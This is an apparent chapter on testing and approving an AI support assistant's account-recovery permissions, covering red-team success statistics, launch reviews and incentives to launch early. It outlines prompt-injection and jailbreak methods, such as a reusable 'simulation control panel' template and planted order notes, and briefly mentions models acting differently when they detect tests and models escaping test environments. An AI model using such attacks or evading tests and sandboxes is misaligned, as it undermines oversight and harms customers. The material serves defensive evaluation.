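Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but a newer model isn't necessarily harder to manipulate. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that resistance to jailbreaks got worse in some respects and that it adjusted the models' refusals in response. Jailbreaks and prompt injection are different attacks, so this doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is easier to hijack than GPT-6 Astra was. But because a new version can be weaker in some respects, a company should look up the results for the exact version it plans to use and repeat its own tests when it switches.

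The 99.99% figures measure how often a model keeps to its instructions when a user tries to override them. They don't cover an impostor who just asks for a reset link, because that request doesn't try to override any instructions.

### How many attempts are enough

Suppose the retailer's testers make 300 independent attempts to take over an account through the assistant, and all of them fail. The true success rate $p$ could still be above zero. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

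$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

For any large number of clean tests $n$, the limit is roughly $3/n$.

An attacker only has to succeed once. At a success rate of 0.5%, the same as Claude Opus 4.5's in the 2026 competition, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has a chance of

$$1 - 0.995^{500} \approx 92\%$$

The next table combines the two calculations, showing the highest plausible success rate for each number of clean tests and what an attacker could do at that rate.

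| Tests without a success | Highest plausible rate | Attacker's chance in 5 tries | Attacker's chance in 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 39% | Nearly 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 4.9% |

These are worst cases, and the true rate after 300 clean tests may well be zero. But a company that wants 95% confidence that an attacker's chance of success is below 5% needs about 58 clean tests for every attempt the attacker can make. If attackers can make 500 attempts, it needs roughly 29,000 clean tests, too many to run without an automated attacker. If the back-end program locks account recovery after five failed attempts, 292 are enough. Limiting attempts may therefore be a much easier way to gain confidence than more testing.

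A limit on attempts per account protects individual customers, but many thieves don't care whose account they get. If 0.1% of attempts succeed, five attempts on each of 10,000 accounts would yield about 50 takeovers. The retailer also needs a limit on total attempts across all accounts.

### Why real attempts are not independent

These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. In real attempts that chance varies, which can help either the attacker or the defender.

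Repeating an attack sometimes helps less than the formula predicts. CRAFT succeeded in 70% of single runs against the airline agent, so four independent tries should have succeeded at least once in 99% of scenarios ($1 - 0.3^4$). They did so in 85%, or 17 of 20. All four tries failed in the other three scenarios, probably because the request or the rule left less room for a false story.

A low average success rate is little reassurance if attackers can choose their target. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success on a tenth of an assistant's tasks and no chance on the rest, for an average of 0.5%. An attacker limited to one random task has only about a 10% chance of success, even after 500 attempts, while one who knows which tasks are weak has a 92% chance within 50 attempts. Claude Opus 4.5's results in the 2026 competition varied in a similar way. Its average was low, but participants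 succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios and failed in the rest.

Attackers can also reuse attacks that work. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Someone who has found one of these attacks therefore has at least a 50% chance of success on the next attempt, up from 0.5%. Some attacks also work across scenarios and models. One participant used a template that presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, and it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes to the wording.

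The same problem affects the retailer's own tests. If 300 attempts consist of ten rewordings of each of 30 tricks, and each trick tends to work or fail regardless of wording, the retailer has effectively run about 30 tests. The highest plausible rate then rises from 1% to 9.5%. A useful test report would give the number of distinct tricks as well as the number of attempts.

US government testers had already included repeated attempts in their agent-hijacking tests of January 2025. Counting only first attempts understates the risk whenever an attacker can try again, which nearly every public chat window allows.

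### What a clean result leaves open

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is evidence only about similar attacks by similar people on the same version of the system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

The biggest gap in a red-team test is often its scope. A company may hire red-teamers to attack the chat window but leave out the phone desk, the staff tools and the supplier that runs the chat, because they belong to other departments or firms. At the retailer, such a test would miss a thief who uses order details from the assistant to get past the phone desk, or who steals the supplier's copy of the access token.

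The retailer needs testers who understand account fraud as well as testers who can manipulate models. People who win prompt-injection contests may never have hijacked a phone number, bought a leaked password or impersonated a customer. A fraud investigator or an experienced recovery agent would think to start with a stolen inbox and see how much access it gives them. Ideally, the two groups should work together, since the worst attacks may combine genuine but stolen proof of identity with a manipulated assistant.

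Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, which already did it often. The finding comes from OpenAI's wider safety tests, so it may or may not apply to attacks like these. As a precaution, testers can give the invented customers realistic names, order histories and spelling mistakes, instead of naming them "Test User 1".

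If the retailer responds to each successful attack by making the assistant stricter, the assistant may start refusing honest customers. The testers should therefore run a set of ordinary requests after every fix and record how many the assistant still completes.

Finally, the results start to go out of date as soon as the testers leave. The support manager can edit the assistant's standing instructions, the model's developer may retire the tested version, and a programmer may add a seventh tool. The retailer can automatically run the access tests and replay the saved attacks after each change. People also need to attack the system again after a new model, a new tool or a change to account recovery, because the saved attacks cover only known tricks.

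## Internal review and the decision to launch

Test results protect people only if they reach someone who can act on them, which a launch review at the retailer should ensure. In that review, people who didn't build the assistant decide which permissions it gets and on what conditions, and name who is responsible for the remaining risks.

### One decision per permission

The review should refuse, grant with conditions, or grant each permission separately, rather than hold a single vote on the support assistant. Six tools make $2^6 = 64$ possible assistants, and an all-or-nothing vote considers only the one with no tools and the one with all six. It also lets the dangerous tool through with the safe ones, because nobody wants to delay order tracking over an argument about contact emails.

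For each permission, the reviewers should ask what an attacker who controlled the model could do with it, and what safeguards outside the model would stop them. They should also ask what customers would lose if the assistant didn't have the permission. Sometimes they would lose very little. For example, if the assistant can't change contact emails, a logged-in customer can still use the form on her account page.

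One permission can make another more dangerous, so it makes sense to decide first whether to allow actions that could enable an account takeover, and then judge the other permissions based on that decision.

### Who can stop the launch

The head of the team that built the assistant shouldn't have the last word on whether to launch it. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an investigation for the US broadcaster NPR, quotes Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022. Krieger said that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company doesn't judge them mainly on privacy. Meta judges product teams on how quickly they launch products.

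At the retailer, the head of security could have the power to refuse any permission. That creates the opposite problem, because someone who is blamed for every breach but never for a delay has a reason to refuse everything. The product head should therefore be able to appeal to the chief executive, who can overrule the refusal in writing and then takes responsibility for that risk. A small retailer without a head of security could give the power to a senior manager outside the product team and pay a consultant to advise them.

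A reviewer who can only comment is much weaker than one who can delay a launch, because the product can still go out after the reviewer correctly identifies a flaw. In 2025, The Information reported that Meta's privacy teams might lose authority over decisions to delay launches, according to EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight*.

### What evidence to demand

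The reviewers need the permission map first. They should check a few rows against the live system, because whoever drew up the map may have copied it from the design documents. If an access token can do more than its row lists, that is a reason to send the whole map back.

Test results should include the number of attempts, the number of distinct attack methods, the versions tested and every successful attack, including those the team has since blocked. Without these details, "no critical findings" could mean that 3,000 attacks failed or that one person tested for an afternoon. The testers should also list what they weren't allowed to attack.

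Every unresolved risk needs one person as its owner, with a date for fixing it and the authority to switch off the permission in the meantime. If the owner is "the platform team", each member can reasonably assume that a colleague is dealing with it.

The rollback plan has to cover staffing as well as software. If the assistant handles 400 password resets a day and a support worker needs ten minutes for each, switching it off would create about 67 hours of work a day, enough for eight or nine full-time staff. If the retailer has already let those people go, its managers will hesitate to switch the assistant off during an attack. The retailer should rehearse the plan before launch, including cancelling the assistant's tokens.

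Finally, the approval should expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it, and earlier if the retailer changes the model, the tools, the standing instructions or any recovery route. An attack on another company's assistant is also a good reason to review the approval.

### A sample decision

The retailer's product team requests three of the six permissions for the first launch. The other three stay off because nobody has made a case for them yet. The decision is valid for six months and covers only the versions tested.

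| | Change the contact email | Send a password-reset link | Read orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision** | Refused | Granted with conditions | Granted |
| **Who could use it** | Logged-in customers | Anyone in the chat | Logged-in customers, for their own orders |
| **Worst outcome if an attacker controls the model** | Takeover of the customer's account | A flood of unwanted reset emails | Hidden text in an order note misleads the customer |
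| **Access tests** | 5 of 6 passed | 2 of 2 passed | 1 of 1 passed |
| **Red-team attempts** | 300, using 40 tricks; 2 takeovers | 600, using 60 tricks; no link sent to an unlisted address | 300, using 30 tricks; nobody else's orders shown |
| **Conditions** | None; the chat directs customers to the account page | Only to an address on file; three per account per day; a daily limit across all accounts; no access to customer records in this chat | None beyond the customer's own token |
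| **Unresolved risk** | None from the assistant while the permission is off | A thief who already reads the customer's mail can use the link | The misleading order note |
| **Owner** | Head of engineering, for the repair | Head of customer accounts | Head of support |
| **Rollback** | Already off | Switch off the tool; direct visitors to the "forgot password" page | Switch off the tool; direct customers to their order page |
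| **New review** | After the repair, with all tests repeated | If daily resets double, or the login rules change | If the assistant gains a tool that changes records |

The refusal is based on one failed test. A tester who controlled a customer's inbox reset the password, logged in with it and changed the contact email the next day, which the seven-day rule should have prevented. The token that the assistant sent to the back-end program showed that the customer had used a password, but didn't include the date of the last reset. The account page does send that date, so customers can keep using the page while engineers repair the token.

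Two of the 300 attempts succeeded, both through the same fault, and anyone who knows about that fault can repeat the attack at will. The product team might object that so few attempts succeeded, but the success rate is a poor guide to the risk once the testers have found a cause.

The reset permission, by contrast, is acceptable because the back-end program compares the address with the customer record, and the access tests confirmed that it does. The 600 failed attempts would not be reassuring on their own if the model decided where the link goes. They leave a success rate of up to 0.5% plausible if they were independent, and up to 4.9% if they amount to only 60 distinct tests.

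The last column depends on the first. If the assistant has no tool that can change a record, a malicious order note can still make it tell the customer something false, but can't make it give away her account. The retailer has to reconsider the order notes too if it later lets the assistant change email addresses.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta used to require something like this review for every product change, and teams couldn't release an update to billions of users until risk assessors approved it. Allyn and Bond obtained internal documents from 2025 showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would complete a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. Before launch, the team itself would verify that it had met those requirements. People would still review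 some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and audited the automated decisions. The documents showed that it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, went further in IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, saying that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". But he confirmed that Meta uses the questionnaire and the automated steps. People write the rules in advance, software applies them, and anything the rules flag or don't cover goes to a person.

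Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a decision. If Sherman is right, a person set the rule, but nobody necessarily reviews each launch. That can be adequate for a known danger. For example, requiring every reset tool to pass an automated test with an unlisted address would protect accounts better than having a committee read a design document. Such rules work less well against a takeover that nobody has thought of, or one that requires two products.

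The weak point is that the team verifies its own work. Engineers who believe the tool checks the address against the account will honestly answer yes on a review form, even if they are wrong. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

We can infer little about safety from the 90% figure without knowing which launches fall into the other 10%. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes, 20 of which could expose accounts to takeover, and its questionnaire sends 100 changes to human reviewers, including 16 of the 20. The other four dangerous changes then launch without review by anyone outside the team. If the company audits a random 5% of the 900 automated decisions, it has about a 19% chance of picking any of the four. It would do better to audit every change that affects login or account recovery.

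Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality needs more AI in its reviews, with humans checking it. Other former employees were more worried, and one expected "more stuff launching faster, with less rigorous scrutiny". Despite the change, decisions about products and data in the European Union were to stay with Meta's Irish headquarters.

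The evidence doesn't show that the new process caused the Instagram takeovers, although Meta announced the wider rollout of its support assistant about ten months after NPR's report. Meta's letter to the states doesn't describe how the company reviewed the recovery tool, and human assessors might also have missed the fault if they had only read about the address check instead of testing it.

### Two security chiefs and their warnings

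A review can also fail because its findings never reach the people with the power to act. Two former security chiefs have accused their companies of something similar, and both companies deny it.

Twitter hired Peiter Zatko as its security chief after the 2020 takeovers and fired him in January 2022. In a complaint to US regulators that became public that August, Zatko alleged that about half of Twitter's employees had access to its live systems and user data, and that executives had misled the board about the company's security. Twitter called the complaint inaccurate and said it had fired him for poor performance.

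New York's Department of Financial Services had already found weak access controls at Twitter when it investigated the 2020 takeovers. That finding makes Zatko's claim about access easier to believe, but it covers a period before he joined and doesn't show what Twitter had fixed by 2022 or what executives told the board. The allegation about the board matters more for a launch review. If the executives who want a launch also summarise its risks for the board, the head of security needs a way to send the board the original findings.

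Attaullah Baig, who says he was head of security at WhatsApp, sued its owner Meta in September 2025. He alleges that Meta ignored serious weaknesses, including excessive employee access to sensitive user data and the takeover of 100,000 accounts a day, according to *WhatsApp's former security chief is 'not done fighting'*. About 1,500 engineers had such access, according to the complaint. A rate of 100,000 takeovers a day would be more than 200 times the average in the Instagram breach, although Baig's figure presumably covers every way of hijacking an account and the Instagram figure only one fault. Meta denies the claims and says it dismissed Baig for poor performance.

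The timing of Baig's firing suggests retaliation, but it would also fit Meta's explanation if managers had documented poor work before he complained. Meta fired him in February 2025, less than two months after he told Mark Zuckerberg that he had gone to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the suit, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025), this was also a month after he told Meta about a retaliation complaint to the Labor Department.

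No court has decided whether the security claims are true. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the suit but allowed Baig to amend it. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) reports that he did not sufficiently allege that he had reported violations of SEC disclosure rules, or set out the elements of securities or wire fraud. Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* adds that his reports didn't relate to internal accounting controls. The law he relied on protects people who report certain financial offences, so it may not protect an employee who correctly reports a security flaw.

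By late October 2026, Baig had filed a fourth version of the complaint and Meta had asked the judge to dismiss it permanently. Meta argued that this version repeats rejected theories and still doesn't show that the managers responsible knew about his protected reports, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*.

The retailer can't settle either dispute, but it can avoid a similar one. The head of security can record each objection in the launch decision, and whoever overrules an objection can sign beside it, so that nobody has to work out years later who knew what.

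### When findings did change a product

There is little public evidence of successful internal reviews, because a permission that a company refuses before launch never causes a breach for reporters to investigate, but some cases are documented.

Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude for Chrome, is the closest case to the retailer's. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that planted instructions had succeeded in 23.6% of its test attacks before it added new defences and in 11.2% afterwards. An 11.2% success rate is high for software that can use a customer's logged-in accounts, and a strict reviewer might have refused the launch altogether. Anthropic instead responded to the findings by limiting the first release to 1,000 paying users and blocking the assistant from some high-risk categories of website, including financial services.

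Anthropic also declined to publicly release Mythos, a model it announced in April 2026, out of concern that people would use it for widespread attacks on software. Two months later it released Claude Fable 5, which Isaac and Tan describe as a restricted version. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes delay a valuable product over a safety concern. But the concern was about what users might do with the model, which is a different question from whether an assistant should be able to reset a password.

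OpenAI's record is mixed. It adjusted GPT-6.2 after its jailbreak tests, but the New York Times reported that it ignored security concerns staff had raised months before the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The report, relayed in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, draws on company emails in which executives called for faster testing. OpenAI now faces a class action over the hack.

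Each of these companies decided for itself whether to act on what it found. An outside auditor could make findings harder to ignore, and six AI companies have promised to hire one.

### What the White House accord covers

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers the companies promised: internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from all of them. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to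 enforce it.

The companies set dates on 3 December, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. By 31 December, they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have the board committees meet by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The auditors may also start before the standards exist, which would make it hard to say whether a control meets them.

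The accord barely covers product permissions, if at all. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the first layer, which concerns the "capabilities and alignment" of models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. None of the four layers deals with account recovery, customers' identities or the tools a company connects to a support assistant.

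The companies promised to ensure that their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which arguably covers an assistant that sends a stranger someone else's reset link. The December statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* uses similar words. But Meta says that its tool "functioned as intended" and that a check elsewhere failed. An auditor who accepted that distinction would have no reason to test the reset tool. The promise also seems aimed at a different problem, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents before the accord in which models under test got beyond their test environments.

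The scope could still widen. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on the US outlet Semafor, says the companies have not yet fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor. If Meta's standards in January covered actions on customers' accounts, its auditor could check whether the assistant verifies an address before sending a reset. Otherwise, Meta could pass its audit with the Instagram fault still in place.

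The accord changes nothing directly for most companies that deploy assistants. Microsoft, ServiceNow and Salesloft aren't signatories, and neither is a retailer that builds on someone else's model. A clean audit of the model's developer wouldn't show whether the retailer's own token gives access to too many accounts. To get an outside opinion on that, the retailer has to hire its own auditor.

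## Incentives to launch early and grant wide access

A launch review like the retailer's takes time, and the company can see in its financial records what each month of delay costs. Most of the harm from a takeover may never appear in those records, because other people suffer it.

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical weaknesses do. He had studied fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. US banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security, because they spent it more effectively.

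Anderson concluded that problems are likely when "the party who is in a position to protect a system" isn't the one that suffers if the protection fails. How this applies to the retailer depends on the kind of account. If someone takes over a staff account, the retailer bears much of the loss itself, as MGM did. If someone takes over a customer's account, the customer suffers, although the retailer controls the checks. If someone takes over the retailer's shop page on a social network, the retailer loses sales, while the platform decides how account recovery works.

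A company with a lot to lose can still be poorly protected, as when MGM's own help desk apparently let the attackers in. Clorox fits Anderson's argument better because an outside contractor ran its help desk, while Clorox suffered the disruption.

### A launch that pays only for the company

Suppose a company saves $10 million a month by launching an assistant early, with an account-recovery tool that is only partly tested. Each month there is a 5% chance of a wave of takeovers that would cost the company $50 million and its users $300 million.

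| | Company | Users | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly saving | $10 million | – | $10 million |
| Loss if the wave happens | $50 million | $300 million | $350 million |
| Expected monthly loss (5%) | $2.5 million | $15 million | $17.5 million |
| Expected monthly result | +$7.5 million | −$15 million | −$7.5 million |

The company launches, although the total expected loss exceeds the saving. Nobody there has to be reckless or misjudge the risk. If $p$ is the monthly chance of a wave, the company gains from launching when

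$$50p < 10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p < 20\%$$

but the company and its users gain together only when

$$350p < 10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p < 2.9\%$$

Between those two values, the company profits from a launch that does more harm than good. If users could recover half of their losses from the company, it would bear $200 million of the loss instead of $50 million, and the launch would no longer be profitable at a 5% risk.

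Suppose a month of testing would cut the risk from 5% to 1%. The delay costs the company the $7.5 million it expected to gain that month. Testing also lowers its expected loss after launch from $2.5 million a month to $0.5 million, a saving of $2 million a month, so the testing pays for itself in the fourth month after launch. A company that plans a year ahead should therefore test the tool even if it cares nothing for its users. But a manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's results would lose by testing, because it would save only $4 million in the quarter's two remaining months.

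The example leaves out what users gain from getting help sooner. If that benefit were worth $8 million a month, even the early launch would do slightly more good than harm. Launching a month later, with the lower risk, would produce a net gain of $14.5 million a month.

### Pressure to keep up

Anderson also explained why companies release unfinished software. In some markets, each new user makes a product more valuable to the others, so the first company to attract many users can win nearly all the business. He thought "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" was a rational policy in those markets. His reasoning applies better to companies that sell assistants than to companies that use them. A shopper gains nothing when other shoppers use a retailer's chatbot, and is unlikely to choose a retailer because it launched one first.

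Even so, managers report plenty of pressure. Gartner (2026), which sells research and advice to executives, surveyed customer-service leaders. Three security vendors also published surveys: Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026), Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026) and Okta's *Survey* (2026).

| Survey | Who answered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
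| Gartner | 321 customer-service leaders, October 2025 | 91% reported pressure from executives to implement AI |
| Trend Micro | 3,700 business and IT decision-makers | 67% had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns |
| Delinea | 2,001 IT decision-makers in seven countries, all using or piloting AI | 90% reported pressure on security teams to loosen access controls; about 20% called it strong |
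| Okta | 150 people at companies that buy software | Companies want to automate, but not at the expense of security |

Gartner's 91% figure measures pressure to adopt AI, not pressure to skip security checks. A chief executive who demands an assistant by spring could also pay for more testers. An earlier Gartner survey put the figure at 77%, according to *77% of Customer Support Leaders Feel Pressure from Execs to Deploy AI* (Roche, 2025). Pressure may well have grown, but differences in the questions or the people surveyed could also explain the gap.

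Trend Micro's question is more relevant, but it is easy to say yes to. IT Brief New Zealand's *Australian boards pressured to rush AI despite risks* (2026) describes it as covering projects with "potential security or compliance risks", and nearly every AI project has some. A more informative result is that one in seven called their concerns "extreme" but were overridden. Trend Micro doesn't make clear whether that is one in seven of everyone surveyed (14%) or of those who felt pressured (about 10%).

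Delinea's 90% figure refers to organisations that pressure security teams to loosen controls, which a team can still refuse to do. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Forces Trade-Off Between Speed and Identity Security, Study Finds* (2026) overstated this by reporting that 90% of organisations were forcing teams to loosen controls. Delinea also asked what happens when security conflicts with speed. Fewer than a third of respondents said their companies consistently enforce the security requirements. About a quarter said they grant exceptions case by case, and another quarter said they temporarily switch controls off or grant permanent privileges.

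The vendors' interests are a reason to discount all these figures. Delinea and Trend Micro sell protection against the dangers they describe. Okta's more reassuring result also suits its business, because it implies that software makers need better security to win customers. Delinea surveyed only companies that were using or piloting AI, so it missed any that had held back because of security concerns. The narrower answers are probably more reliable, and they suggest that between a tenth and a fifth of respondents had faced severe pressure. However, they concern AI in general, so they don't show how often pressure leads companies to release an untested recovery tool to customers.

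### Support costs and staff cuts

The evidence that companies want to spend less on support staff is stronger. Gartner (2026) surveyed 199 service leaders in April and May 2026 and found that AI spending had risen by 38% while total support budgets had grown by 2%. In a budget that matched both averages, non-AI spending must have fallen if AI had previously made up more than about 5% of the total ($0.02 / 0.38$). Gartner reports that leaders are moving money away from labour and overhead.

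Gradual team reductions are more common than layoffs. In a survey of 321 leaders in autumn 2025, Gartner (2026) found that 31% had made AI-driven layoffs of frontline staff or planned them by the end of March 2027, while 63% were shrinking their teams by not replacing people who left. The survey also found that 85% were giving their human agents extra duties.

The retailer could save money on support without giving an assistant control of accounts, by letting it track orders and keeping people on account recovery. But recovery can be a large part of the saving. The 400 daily resets in the retailer's rollback plan would occupy eight or nine full-time staff, and a manager who has promised to cut the budget will find it hard to keep that work with people.

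At Meta, the assistant had few human agents to replace, at least for ordinary users. When Meta was testing it in December 2025, the most reliable way to reach live support was a paid subscription, according to Engadget's *Meta says it's fixing its broken support system*. Meta may therefore have been avoiding the cost of hiring agents rather than saving the wages of existing ones.

### Counting solved cases

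Many customer service leaders use AI to improve first-contact resolution, according to Gartner. This metric measures how often a company solves a problem without the customer having to get in touch again, so an account takeover completed in one chat also counts as a success.

The metrics that Meta published in March have the same weakness. Besides the five-second response time, Meta reported that most people who gave feedback had a positive experience. Neither result would be worse if some of those people were impostors, who would also have good reason to be satisfied.

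Suppose the retailer gets 10,000 recovery requests a month, 100 of them from thieves. A loose check approves 95% of all requests. A strict one approves 90% of the honest requests and 1% of the fraudulent ones.

| | Loose check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Honest customers helped | 9,405 | 8,910 |
| Accounts given to thieves | 95 | 1 |
| Reported resolution rate | 95.0% | 89.1% |

A manager who saw only the last row would prefer the loose check, and the 95 takeovers would count in its favour. The retailer could instead subtract every recovery that the account holder disputes within 30 days. That number would arrive a month late and leave out victims who couldn't reach the retailer, but disputed takeovers would no longer count in the loose check's favour.

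There is little direct evidence that such targets cause takeovers. Gartner's survey shows that first-contact resolution is a common goal, but not how companies reward it. Isaac and Tan's article describes internal Meta documents that might have settled the question for Instagram, but it mentions no targets for the assistant.

### Why broad access is convenient

In 2001, most programs on Microsoft's Windows NT ran with administrator privileges, even though the system had access controls. Anderson attributed this to Microsoft's need to attract software developers, whose work would have been harder under strict controls. Users would bear the consequences of lax controls.

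An engineer connecting the retailer's assistant faces a similar choice. If she gives it a narrow token and forgets a permission, the assistant fails in front of a customer and she gets the complaint. A token that covers everything works the first time and will probably work with the next tool too. It causes harm only if someone steals it or hijacks the assistant, perhaps years after she has changed jobs.

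In Delinea's survey, 73% of respondents agreed that standing access for AI agents and other programs increases risk, and 74% said they needed it to keep systems running. If everyone answered both questions, at least 47% held both views. Long-lived credentials were the most common arrangement, at 35%. Only 17% mainly granted access when a program needed it, and 8% used short-lived access.

Haste is only part of the reason companies keep standing access. In Delinea's survey, 25% of respondents said the biggest barrier to reducing it was performance or reliability, 18% named the business's expectations of speed, and 44% named a lack of alternatives, limited tools or older systems. Delinea sells a way to replace standing access, so it benefits if readers think such access is dangerous. It has less reason to exaggerate worries about reliability, since those would put customers off its product.

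Temporary exceptions also tend to last. Gerald Auger, who heads the security training company Simply Cyber, told Delinea that in his experience companies never switch the disabled controls back on.

Competition between suppliers may not help, because buyers can't easily see which assistant is safer. Anderson borrowed the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market in which half the cars are good and worth $3,000 each, and half are bad and worth $1,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer $2,000, the owners of good cars refuse to sell, and the price drops to $1,000. A supplier that spends six months building narrow permissions has a similar problem if its assistant looks the same as a cheaper one in a sales demonstration.

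### What faster recovery is worth

Slow support also harms users. In their original *Class Action Complaint* (2024) against Meta, Sara Isgur's lawyers describe hackers who posted inappropriate content from stolen accounts and posed as the victims to solicit their contacts. Swift's *US judge rejects Meta defense on hacked Facebook accounts but dismisses claims* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs say Meta wouldn't let them delete the hijacked accounts. An assistant that restored such an account on the first evening could prevent weeks of harm.

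Customers seem open to AI support. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 of them in February and March. Half said that companies' use of generative AI made support easier, but 87% considered it essential to be able to reach a person.

The best-known figure in favour of AI support is Meta's 30% rise in the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada. Meta announced the figure while the assistant was still in testing, but later coverage made it sound like a result of the assistant. Isaac and Tan report that Meta credited its automated customer-service "agents" with a 30% increase in the number of users who recovered accounts.

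A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean that more people recovered their accounts, because Meta also reported that new account hacks had fallen by more than 30% worldwide. If hacks fell by 30% in the US and Canada too, and the success rate rose by 30%, the number of people recovering accounts would have dropped by 9% ($0.7 \times 1.3 = 0.91$), which would still be good news because fewer people would have been hacked.

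Meta's figure also doesn't show how many accounts went to impostors, whether Meta would have counted those recoveries as successes, or how long honest users waited.

Even so, Meta's changes to account recovery could easily have helped more people than the Instagram breach harmed. Meta reported that 20,225 accounts were breached. If the changes raised the recovery success rate from 40% to 52%, Meta would have restored that many extra accounts for about every 169,000 hacked. If the rate rose from 10% to 13%, it would have taken about 674,000 hacked accounts. Either number is plausible for a company with billions of users.

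That would be a good argument for AI-assisted recovery, but not for launching before the address check worked, since users with a working email on file could have had the same quick help with the check in place.

### What a takeover costs the company

In the worked example, $50 million represents all the potential costs to the company: a lower share price, lawsuits, fines, contract claims and higher insurance premiums. The real total for the Instagram takeovers is unknown. Neither Reuters nor Isaac and Tan report a fine, a settlement or an insurance payment.

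The fall in Meta's share price is the hardest penalty to interpret, though it looks the harshest. The shares fell by more than 5% after news of the takeovers. They had fallen by more than 6% in April, when Meta raised its forecast for AI spending (Reuters, *Meta shares fall on concerns over AI spending, legal scrutiny*, 2026), and they fell by 8% in July after disappointing results and projections (Semafor, *Meta plunges on AI spending scrutiny*, 2026). For a company worth $1 trillion, a 5% fall is $50 billion, or about $2.5 million for each of the 20,225 people affected. The breach can hardly have cost Meta that much directly, so investors were probably reacting to wider doubts about its AI plans.

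Users have found it hard to win compensation in court. In January 2026, Judge William Orrick dismissed the claims in Isgur's case because the users had not identified any promises in Meta's terms that the company broke, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026). He allowed them to try again. Daily Journal's *Meta can't rely on terms of service to bar hacked account lawsuit* (2026) reports that he also rejected Meta's argument that its terms protected it from the suit.

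By 30 June, Meta was asking the judge to dismiss a third amended complaint. MLex's *Meta files reply for dismissing amended US claims over hackers' actions* (2026) describes Meta's argument that a line in its terms about deleting content "at any time" is not an absolute guarantee. More than 21 months after they sued, the users were still trying to get past the motion-to-dismiss stage. However, the January ruling means that a company can't count on its terms of service to block every claim.

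Business customers are better placed than the retailer's shoppers to recover losses, because they can negotiate their contracts, while the shoppers have to accept the retailer's terms. Clorox is claiming $380 million from Cognizant, and can point to a procedure that Cognizant was supposed to follow. The retailer could likewise make its chat supplier liable for losses from a stolen token.

Fines could be much larger than $50 million. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets regulators fine a large company up to 2% of its worldwide annual revenue for inadequate security. Meta's revenue was $56.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Capital Brief's *Meta shares fall as AI spending jumps and child safety risks mount*. At that rate, 2% of a year's revenue would be about $4.5 billion. The maximum is a poor guide to the likely fine, and the law may not apply here, since it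 is unclear whether the attackers took over any European users' accounts. Meta's net income that quarter was $26.8 billion, so a $50 million penalty would equal about four hours of profit.

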